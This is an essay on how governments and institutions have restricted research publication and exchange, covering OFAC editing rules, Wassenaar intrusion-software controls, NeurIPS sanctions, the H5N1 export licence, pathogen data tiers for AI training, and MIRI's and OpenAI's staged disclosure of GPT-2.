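The best argument for the NSA's approach is that a company that finds an attack has to store it somewhere, and it could be stolen. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, a foreign intelligence service might steal an unpublished attack while the cipher's users still knew nothing about it. A small team with strict security would reduce that risk and still allow some research. But a thief who stole the model instead could have it search for the weakness again, and the arrangement would not cover companies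 and governments that had received no such request.

A small team coordinating with the NSA would also give early knowledge of weak ciphers to an agency whose job includes reading foreign messages. Davida's generation had the same worry. Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, and acknowledged that only people with access to classified information could answer. In December 2026 the agency publicly urged users to abandon the affected ciphers, which counts somewhat against the suspicion, because a government that wanted to exploit them would have good reason not to do so. But the New York Times reported that the NSA had spent months testing cryptographic standards with its own AI and had kept the results closely guarded.

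Nothing in the reports suggests that the request had legal force, so the Freedman safeguards probably do not apply to it, but they are still useful as a checklist. The published accounts mention no end date for the pause, no outside body to review it, and no duty on the agency to show that a particular line of research was dangerous. The voluntary scheme of 1981 at least let a dissatisfied author appeal to a committee, and its figures showed scientists how rarely the agency objected.

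## Licence rules for cross-border exchange in computing research

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, held its cryptography symposium despite a warning that doing so might break export law. About 25 years later it stopped correcting the grammar in papers from Iran because it feared breaking an embargo. Licence rules have since disrupted cross-border reporting of security flaws and peer review for a leading AI conference. Officials wrote all these rules for other purposes, such as isolating a hostile government or stopping the sale of spyware, but researchers or their lawyers concluded that the wording also covered ordinary research.

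### Editing as an export to Iran

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American embargoes, which in 2003 covered Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, among others. The embargoes barred Americans from supplying services as well as goods, but Congress had made an exception for information. A 1988 amendment, quoted in a later OFAC ruling (OFAC, 2004), barred the President from acting to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of informational materials in any format. Howard Berman, a congressman from California, wrote the amendment. In *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, Berman (2004) explained that he had wanted to spread American ideas in countries with oppressive governments and to protect Americans' access to information from abroad.

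OFAC read the Berman Amendment narrowly, as protecting only works that were complete when the transaction took place and not any "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of them. Some limit was necessary, because otherwise an American consultant could design a factory for the Iranian government, deliver the plans as a document and claim that they were exempt as information.

The IEEE came to OFAC's attention by accident in the summer of 2001, when a bank flagged a payment that the society was trying to make to an institution in Iran, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004). The payment was for a conference venue in Tehran. The society then asked what else might be illegal and restricted its own activities while it waited for an answer. Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004) reported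 that the IEEE still sent Iranian manuscripts to reviewers but stopped editing them, and printed about 30 in a year exactly as accepted. It also withdrew e-mail addresses, database access and conference discounts from members in the embargoed countries. Most of its roughly 1,800 Iranian members left.

Suber (2003), a campaigner for open access to research, posted an excerpt from OFAC's reply of 30 September 2003. OFAC wrote that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing inappropriate words might enhance a manuscript, so Americans could not do these things for authors in Iran "unless specifically licensed". It allowed peer review, so a reviewer could tell an Iranian author that a theorem was false, provided that the reviewer did not alter or enhance the text in substance.

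The rule applied only to authors in a few countries, but it covered work on any subject, from physics to poetry. Berman wrote that it had endangered a book of poems by Iranian dissidents.

American learned societies interpreted the same law differently. The American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science refused to comply. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *Publishers will sue U.S. government* (2004), Marc Brodsky, the institute's director, said the institute had decided it was not violating any law. The American Chemical Society's head of publications thought the society had good legal grounds to challenge OFAC, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013). The IEEE said it had to obey the law of the country where it was headquartered, and more than 5,000 of its members signed a petition against its policy.

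The IEEE had asked OFAC a direct question, so it could not easily have pleaded ignorance after receiving the reply. In theory, an editor who corrected a manuscript without a licence risked a fine and prison. These risks help explain the IEEE's caution, which is easy to criticise because other publishers ignored OFAC's interpretation and the government later abandoned it.

### From the 2004 ruling to a general licence

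In February 2004 the IEEE arranged a meeting between OFAC and scholarly publishers. On 3 March Berman wrote to OFAC that its interpretation was "patently absurd". He argued that editing is incidental to publication, so the exception for information should cover it. He added that publishers should not have to choose between printing papers without proper review and not printing them.

OFAC changed its position on 2 April and ruled that peer review was not a prohibited service. Reviewers may point out errors, ask for more data or suggest a different analysis, but the author decides whether to act on the advice and does the rewriting. OFAC therefore concluded that neither the journal nor its reviewers were substituting their own work for the author's. It accepted that the Berman Amendment also covered correcting grammar and formatting equations, because these changes were necessary for publication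 and did not alter a paper's substance. It still counted co-authorship between an American and a scholar in an embargoed country as a prohibited service.

The IEEE returned to normal publishing at once. Allan Adler of the Association of American Publishers objected that the ruling described the IEEE's procedures and did not protect journals that worked differently, although a senior OFAC official told Physics Today that it would apply to others in a similar position. Brodsky disliked the premise that publishers did not enhance what they received, since he hoped that they did. Because of the doubts about the ruling, a university press held back *Dialogues in Cuban Archaeology*, a book that had already passed peer review.

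On 27 September 2004 four groups sued the US Treasury: the scholarly division of the Association of American Publishers, the Association of American University Presses, the writers' organisation PEN American Center and Arcade Publishing. They claimed that OFAC's regulations violated embargo statutes and the First Amendment, according to Physics Today's *Publishers Sue US Treasury* (2004). They wanted a court to strike down the requirement to seek a licence for routine publishing services (PEN American Center, 2004). Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian lawyer and Nobel Peace Prize winner who wanted to publish a memoir in the United States, sued separately.

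OFAC responded in December with a *general licence*, a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. The rule, *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004), authorised all transactions "necessary and ordinarily incident" to publishing books, journals and newspapers. These include commissioning, substantially editing and co-writing a work.

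| Work with an author in Iran | September 2003 | April 2004 | December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review without rewriting | Free | Free | Free |
| Correcting grammar | Licence needed | Free | Free |
| Rewriting in substance | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |
| Writing a paper together | Licence needed | Licence needed | Free |
| Developing software together | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

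The last row matters most to computer scientists. OFAC's general licence does not authorise work on the development, production, design or marketing of software. An American and an Iranian could now write a paper about an algorithm together, but they could not write the program that tested it. In 1995 the State Department had likewise freed Daniel Bernstein's paper on his encryption method but kept control of the code.

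The general licence changed the default for publishing from prohibition to permission, but it did not settle who had the power to decide. OFAC authorised the listed activities only "to the extent" that the law did not already exempt them, so it never conceded that they were outside its authority, and it could try to withdraw the permission through another regulation. The plaintiffs' lawyers, in a statement from PEN American Center, called the new rules "clearly a step in the right direction". The publishers' suit and Ebadi's both ended in 2007, and AUPresses' *The OFAC Lawsuit* describes the outcome as favourable.

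The IEEE's members in Iran waited longer than its authors for a ruling from OFAC. The society's lawyers asked OFAC in July 2004 and again in January 2005 how the embargo rules applied to five kinds of membership activity, and it replied only in May 2005. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine later complained that the society had seemed interested only in relief for its profitable publishing business.

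### What the sanctions officials had to lose

OFAC had reason to resist exempting everything that publishers do. Suppose an engineer in an Iranian missile laboratory cannot find the error in a guidance program. He submits the method as a paper, and three American reviewers find the error for him. The more a journal may do to improve a manuscript, the more technical help it can provide for free, and the embargo on Iran was partly a response to that country's efforts to acquire weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

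Several limits in the general licence address this problem. The licence does not cover customised design or consulting services, even if an American delivers them as a document. It does not apply when the embargoed country's government, or anyone acting on its behalf, is a party. Export controls apply alongside the embargo, so Americans still need permission to send out controlled technical data. They also need it to send any other information covered by the Commerce Department's rules if they know, or have reason to know, that it will help to make certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

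Writers Write's *OFAC Revises Rule Restricting Publishing Activities* quoted the official view that the policy would let dissidents be heard "without undermining our sanctions policy". This is convincing for ordinary editing. A paper from Tehran brings Iranian results to American readers, and editors send back mostly advice about a text that will soon be public. Requiring a licence to correct its grammar added almost no protection beyond the existing export rules, and the requirement applied to thousands of harmless manuscripts as well as to any dangerous one.

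Joint research is a harder case. The Corson panel concluded in 1982 that military know-how travels mainly through long collaboration. OFAC still prohibited such collaboration in April 2004 and permitted it, for written work, in December. The general licence also does not count universities and research institutes as part of an embargoed government, although they may do military research and an American co-author may have no way of finding out. The end-use rule then fails, because it depends on what the American knows or should know. The narrowed rules therefore met the officials' concern about recognisable weapons information but left some risk in collaborations whose purpose is hidden. Excluding software reduced that risk, but it also disadvantaged every Iranian computer scientist who had nothing to do with weapons.

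### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a pact under which some 40 countries agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, and each country writes the agreed list into its own law. In 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list. Just Security explained in an early critique of the wording that the members wanted to control products such as FinFisher, commercial spyware sold to governments.

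The new text defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data or make a program execute outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the *technology* for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical information.

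The controls on that information caused the trouble for researchers. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker into a system. A researcher who finds one usually writes a short program, called a proof of concept, to show that the attack works, and this program may fit the definition of intrusion software. A useful report to the manufacturer explains how the flaw works and how an attacker could exploit it, so the report could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the manufacturer's engineers are abroad, sending them the report is an export.

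The usual exemption for published research was not much help, because researchers normally report a flaw privately so that the manufacturer can repair it before criminals learn of it. Some reports are never published. A researcher who publicly announced an unrepaired flaw might therefore have been legally safer than one who told only the manufacturer.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to write the 2013 controls into its Export Administration Regulations. It also proposed to refuse licences by default for products that could use *zero-day* exploits, meaning attacks on flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that security experts feared the vague definition would stifle the cross-border research needed to counter new attacks.

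Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security firms told the department they objected to a definition that covered their own defensive products, some of which alter a running system's code much as an intruder does. They also said that the controls on technology would cover proofs of concept and tools that search for flaws automatically. According to Learn Export Compliance, there were also worries about products that test a network's defences and antivirus programs that update themselves. BIS responded by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions, which provoked more objections.

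The companies had a commercial interest, since licences would have delayed their work and reduced their sales, but their technical point did not depend on their motives. Attack and defence in computer security use many of the same methods, so a definition based on what software does to a machine will usually include both.

BIS withdrew the proposal. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry representatives that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls on intrusion software and would ask the other Wassenaar members to change them. The members did not agree to all the changes that year. In April 2017 BSA (2017), a software industry association, welcomed the US government's decision to raise the issue again in that year's negotiations.

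The members reached agreement in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had taken part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the group had added clarifications on vulnerability disclosure and on *cyber incident response*, which means dealing with an attack that has already happened. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) quoted her statement that cross-border sharing for either purpose no longer needed a licence. Its writer had feared that the earlier wording could seriously hinder people from disclosing flaws and from sharing the tools that control botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

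The exemptions depend on the purpose of an exchange and on who receives the information. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information after an attack with people who have the same responsibility. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a full working attack to a manufacturer in Seoul, but cannot rely on the exemptions to sell the method behind it to a broker who supplies spyware companies.

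The United States then wrote its own version, often called the Cyber Rule. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule still controls products specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. It also controls the technology for developing intrusion software, except when it is exported for disclosure or incident response. Ordinary network testing is also broadly unrestricted, but stricter limits apply to certain countries and governments. The rule is complicated enough that BIS needed another long set of explanations, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), including one on how to classify technology exported under the exemptions.

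An official who favours tight control could object that these exemptions are easy to abuse. A foreign company that receives a report may pass it to its government's hackers before it repairs the flaw. An exporter might describe a sale as disclosure. Because intrusion software is outside the control, someone could hand over a finished exploit without the delivery system and argue that no licence was needed.

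The objection about foreign manufacturers is the strongest of these, and the 2017 text does not resolve it, but a licence would not resolve it well either. The manufacturer needs the report to repair the product, and every user, including American ones, remains exposed until the product is repaired. If a licence officer held the report for a month, any hostile government that already knew of the flaw would have another month to use it. The sale disguised as disclosure is a smaller problem, because a broker is not responsible for repairs and so does not meet the definition.

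For spyware itself, the narrower rule served security better than the broad one. The United States was unwilling to adopt the vaguely worded 2013 text, so for several years American export law lacked the control on products like FinFisher that the text's supporters had wanted. That control could go ahead once researchers had their exemptions.

### Sanctioned institutions at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most influential meetings in AI research. Its main 2026 meeting is in Sydney, but the American foundation that runs the conference must obey American sanctions.

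On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for authors and reviewers that explicitly tied submissions to those sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) called this the first such condition in the conference's history. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities. OFAC had used the same word in its dispute with the IEEE.

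The text referred to OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business. But the handbook's link led to a search tool that also covers other lists, including one of companies whose shares Americans may not buy. That ban does not forbid anyone to review the companies' papers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found dozens of Chinese organisations in the tool's database, including large telecommunications firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those the policy affected.

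Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives the dates of their statements in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit or review papers, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend, and said it would not recognise papers at the 2026 conference as representative work in its own evaluations.

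Objections also came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review despite having no connection with a listed institution, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, thought the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

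NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it was required to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and denied intending to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link, rewrote the text and described the result as consistent with its own past practice and with that of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It would still refuse submissions from institutions and people that American sanctions required it to exclude.

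The Wire China reported in April that the dispute had continued despite the quick correction, with some Chinese scientists declining invitations to help oversee the review of papers. The wrong link cut some of the AI research ties with China that a 2025 US bill had sought to cut by law. The Chinese societies then added their own restrictions, which mainly affected Chinese researchers who wanted to attend.

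A security official could still regret the correction. American agencies have listed Chinese companies because they believe the companies help China's armed forces or its surveillance of citizens. Under the narrower rule, firms on the share-buying list can again get prestige, expert criticism of their work, and contact with researchers they might hire from a leading conference.

The original rule would have denied them little of military value, however. NeurIPS publishes the papers it accepts, so a banned company could still have read every American paper and would have lost only the chance to present its own. Its American competitors would not have seen its methods. A ban on submissions is also a poor way to prevent recruitment, because a company can recruit without having a paper at the conference. If officials fear that a Chinese company will learn production methods from American engineers,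 the Corson panel's reasoning suggests that they should look at long joint projects, which the NeurIPS handbook did not regulate.

The narrower rule keeps the legal bar against Specially Designated Nationals, a list that includes drug traffickers, terrorists and organisations that the Treasury has accused of helping weapons programmes. Global Times counted 873 Chinese entities on the list. This bar may be wider than the law requires for peer review. In April 2004 OFAC ruled that the IEEE could edit and publish work by an author "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", not only work from embargoed countries. But the ruling concerned a journal's procedures. A conference also sells registration and gives authors a platform, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the ruling there.

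The revised rules also gave authors little help in working out whether they could submit. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook posted by early April had one line on institutional eligibility, which referred readers to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury Department maintains the sanctions list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

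## Biology: a licence for an influenza paper and limits on pathogen data

In 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a biology paper because it described an influenza virus that might spread between people. The authors got the licence, but their employer then spent years disputing the government's right to require it. A 2026 proposal would instead control certain new pathogen data, because the data could be used to train AI models to design dangerous viruses.

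### The ferret experiments and the American advice

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that, by 2011, people had caught almost entirely from poultry. It had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human influenza. The result made a human pandemic of H5N1 more plausible, though it did not show that the altered virus would spread between people.

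Ministers and the researchers disagreed about how dangerous the altered virus was. In a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers told the Dutch parliament that the virus had kept its ability to cause disease. The researchers replied that the infected ferrets had become only mildly ill and that none had died of the infection, according to *Bouwen aan biosecurity* (2013) by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW).

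Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent a similar one to Nature. Both journals referred the papers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the research. NIH then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The journals were following a 2003 statement in which editors agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions".

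In December 2011 the board advised against publishing the papers unless the authors removed details that could help someone make or spread the virus. Some critics called this censorship, while others objected to publishing anything at all. The board had no power to enforce its advice, and American law did not stop the authors from posting their work online. They cooperated anyway, and the researchers paused their experiments in January 2012.

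The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the two teams had revised their papers and supplied more information. It recommended publishing both in full, though its members were not unanimous about Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared that spring. The same experts had reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments within about four months. Their first judgement evidently depended partly on how the papers were written. A licensing office would face the same difficulty, but it would have the power to make its first judgement binding.

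### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier still could not publish. An EU regulation of 2009 required a licence to export listed pathogens, including H5N1, or detailed information about how to develop or produce them. The ministers argued in their letter in Tweede Kamer that his manuscript contained such information, so he needed a licence before he offered it to Science, an American journal. According to KNAW, scientists were surprised because the regulation exempted basic scientific research and nobody had applied it to a life-science manuscript before.

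Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, as quoted in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, an article from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without a licence, and he eventually applied under protest.

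On 23 April, thirty experts in health, science and security discussed the papers at the Dutch foreign ministry. Four days later, the responsible minister granted the licence. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had considered the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to accept it. *Science* published the paper in June.

The licence did not delay Fouchier's paper by much. The paper appeared a month or two after Kawaoka's, which had needed no Dutch licence, and the licence may not explain the whole gap. But it is hard to see what the licence protected. An American journal and American officials had already had an earlier version of the manuscript for months, and the Dutch decision relied heavily on their review.

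The government's best defence is that requiring an export licence was its only legal means of stopping publication. Officials saw it that way, according to van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015). Voluntary review worked in this case because the authors and journals cooperated. An author determined to publish instructions for making a pandemic virus could have ignored the American board, just as researchers could ignore the NSA's voluntary scheme.

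### Two rulings and no answer

Erasmus Medical Center objected to the licence requirement and went to court after a minister rejected its objection in December 2012. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* summarises its two arguments, which both relied on exemptions in the regulation. The centre argued first that the study was exempt as basic scientific research, because Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 could spread among mammals. It also argued that his methods were already well known, and that the regulation exempted information in the public domain.

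The District Court of North Holland ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that the regulation existed to stop the spread of weapons, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. The court said scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. It found that Fouchier's work was not, because making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal.

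That last step could remove the exemption from much laboratory science, since experimenters often try to make something happen to understand it. Under NSDD-189, the test is instead whether researchers ordinarily publish such results. Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the study's practical value for monitoring bird flu and developing vaccines and drugs. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier's account was "not so coherent". But he also observed that nearly all science now aims at results that repay its cost. If promising useful results disqualifies a study, scientists could lose the exemption because of the practical benefits they describe in grant applications.

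The regulation listed pathogens by name. Such a list is easy to apply, but it can cover routine work on familiar pathogens and miss a new threat. Fouchier estimated that hundreds of papers a year across the EU would need licences under the court's reading. But the list did not include H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China in 2013 and killed 43 of them, so he expected the ruling not to affect his planned research on it.

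In the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on a procedural ground. It held that the lower court should not have heard Erasmus Medical Center's case, because the center had received the licence. It did not decide whether the study was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for it.

The government continued as before. In October 2015 the health minister told a member of parliament that the ruling left export control intact and that a licence requirement was not an advance ban on publication (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). This is correct, but the procedure makes the requirement hard to challenge. On van der Bruggen's reading, a researcher could still go to court after a refusal or instead of applying, but might then have to wait years for an answer before publishing. An author who applies and gets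 the licence can publish but loses the right to a ruling.

Authors also had little guidance on when the requirement applied. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, but anyone abroad could read the paper online within minutes. Conference talks raised the same problem. Fouchier had described his first results in Malta without a licence, and later stopped discussing the disputed details.

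In 2013 the academy recommended a permanent, independent committee to advise scientists from the funding stage onwards, partly so that concerns would surface before a paper was ready. The government declined, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices belonged to the government and so were not independent, and the academy complained of "the same uncertainty as before", according to Erasmus Magazine.

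### Five levels of pathogen data

The more recent proposal grew out of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons, including by controlling data. Bloomfield, Black and ten colleagues developed the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They wanted governments to limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted by Newsmax). The researchers who backed the earlier call had endorsed the general aim, not every detail of this plan.

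*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping group, gives the details. Its case for controlling data rests on early experiments with AI models trained on biological sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text. Two such models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training, but one improved after further training on viral data. This suggests that when developers leave the data out, it offers little protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

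The paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
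| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Screening in advance |

The authors' claim that most data would stay open is credible for biology as a whole, but less so for virology, because BDL-1 could include new genetic sequences from any virus that infects an animal or a plant. The authors can reply that the conditions at this level are light and that they want to drop restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. However, scientists monitor animal viruses to detect threats before an outbreak, when that exception would not yet apply.

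An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the classification rules under a mandate from Congress. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification, and the board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers who request access to data would get quick answers and could appeal to a neutral body, but the paper is less specific about who would decide individual requests.

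At the two highest levels, scientists would still have to justify their use of the data, because they would need approval. Unlike the Dutch licence, this requirement would apply to a class of data that experts define in advance, with a deadline for decisions and a route of appeal. The deadline will protect researchers only if requests are approved automatically when a committee misses it, and the paper does not specify whether they would be.

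### The comparison with health records

Bloomfield and colleagues' main precedent is medical privacy. "Scientists broadly accept data-access limitations to protect privacy," they wrote in Science, and they argued that governments could treat dangerous pathogen data similarly. England's OpenSAFELY system, for example, lets approved researchers run programs on secured patient records and releases only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues want such *trusted research environments* for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data. They would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data.

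OpenSAFELY and similar systems show that controlled access can support useful research on a large scale, but the authors acknowledge that these systems have not handled large AI training runs. Medical researchers can also usually work without patients' names, so hiding the names does little to hinder them, whereas virologists may need exactly the details that make pathogen data dangerous.

NIH committees can take months to answer requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block research the committee dislikes. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these problems as their reason for demanding deadlines and appeals.

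### Boundaries, access and data already online

The proposal's boundaries are still unclear. The companion paper criticises existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because non-experts cannot apply such a vague test consistently. But it defines its own restricted levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. The authors reply that their levels are a first draft and that the board would turn them into precise rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

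Precise rules would help, but they would bring back some of the weaknesses of the EU's list. In an interview with Lawfare, the authors discussed their choice to classify data by the capability it gives a model and not simply by pathogen. This approach could cover a new virus that no list yet names, but it requires someone to predict what a model will learn. The authors concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that becomes common, either the restricted class will have to grow or the controls will miss much of the danger. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours tiered access but says how broad the controls need to be is an open question.

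Access might also be unequal. Secure environments need expensive computing, and a well-known university will prove its credentials more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country. The H5N1 studies used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia, so scientists in countries that supply samples could have to apply to foreign committees to use the results. The Science paper says biosecurity must not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations, and the companion paper asks Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees supporting its running costs. That would help small American laboratories, but researchers elsewhere would need funding from their own governments or an agreement giving them access.

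A third objection is that much pathogen data is already public and, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) noted, cannot be recalled. The proposal allows for this by restricting only newly created data. The argument is that this would still be useful because producing biological data takes money and expertise, while the computing and coding skills to train a model are becoming common. A blog post on a National Academies report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), supports part of this argument, noting that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. New laboratory measurements of how viruses behave could therefore add a good deal to what a model can learn, which favours controls at the higher levels. The case for BDL-1 is weaker, because model builders already have sequences and structures in quantity.

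Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework for restricting new data can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to agree because none would gain from spreading these capabilities. Until they do, American scientists would have to apply for access to some kinds of data that a laboratory abroad could post publicly.

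## Review of publication and research access by AI developers

In 2018 and 2019 two AI organisations began holding back their own work, though no government had asked them to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, was the more secretive of the two. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

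Soares worried that an insight into how intelligent systems work might help other people build dangerous ones sooner. He also feared that researchers who expected to publish would avoid some ideas altogether, and thought MIRI's researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to publish. Critics of secrecy often make the opposite complaint, that restrictions inhibit people. Peter Junger, for example, censored his writing on encryption because he feared the licence rules.

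MIRI's justification requirement applied only to people who had chosen to work there, but it prevented outsiders from checking the results. In December 2020 the institute reported that the research had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was moving away from that work. Outsiders could not judge whether criticism from other scientists would have helped.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from about eight million web pages, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released the weights of the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, made because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate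 others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

The other versions followed in order of size. A parameter is one of the learned numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Release date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and let outside research groups study the larger versions. It reported their findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, and in a note on the final release. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to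 write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company had seen people discuss misuse but had found "no strong evidence" that anyone had carried it out.

The smaller versions had been public for months, so if the full model had been very dangerous, some sign of harm might have appeared by then. But OpenAI could see only misuse that people discussed openly or detected, and spammers may have had cheaper ways to write spam.

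OpenAI could not control how long its delay lasted. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, released their own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They worked from the published paper, much as a programmer abroad could have rebuilt Daniel Bernstein's cipher from his equations.

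### What researchers thought about review

In September and October 2019, while the full model was still unreleased, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked AI researchers how openly they should share their work (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

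Of the researchers surveyed, 59 per cent agreed that firms, governments and universities doing such research should practise prepublication review, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat. The survey defined this review as a strong norm or policy of having informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing, and the definition gave nobody a veto. The result therefore shows support for discussing risks before publication, but researchers who agreed might still have opposed licensing.

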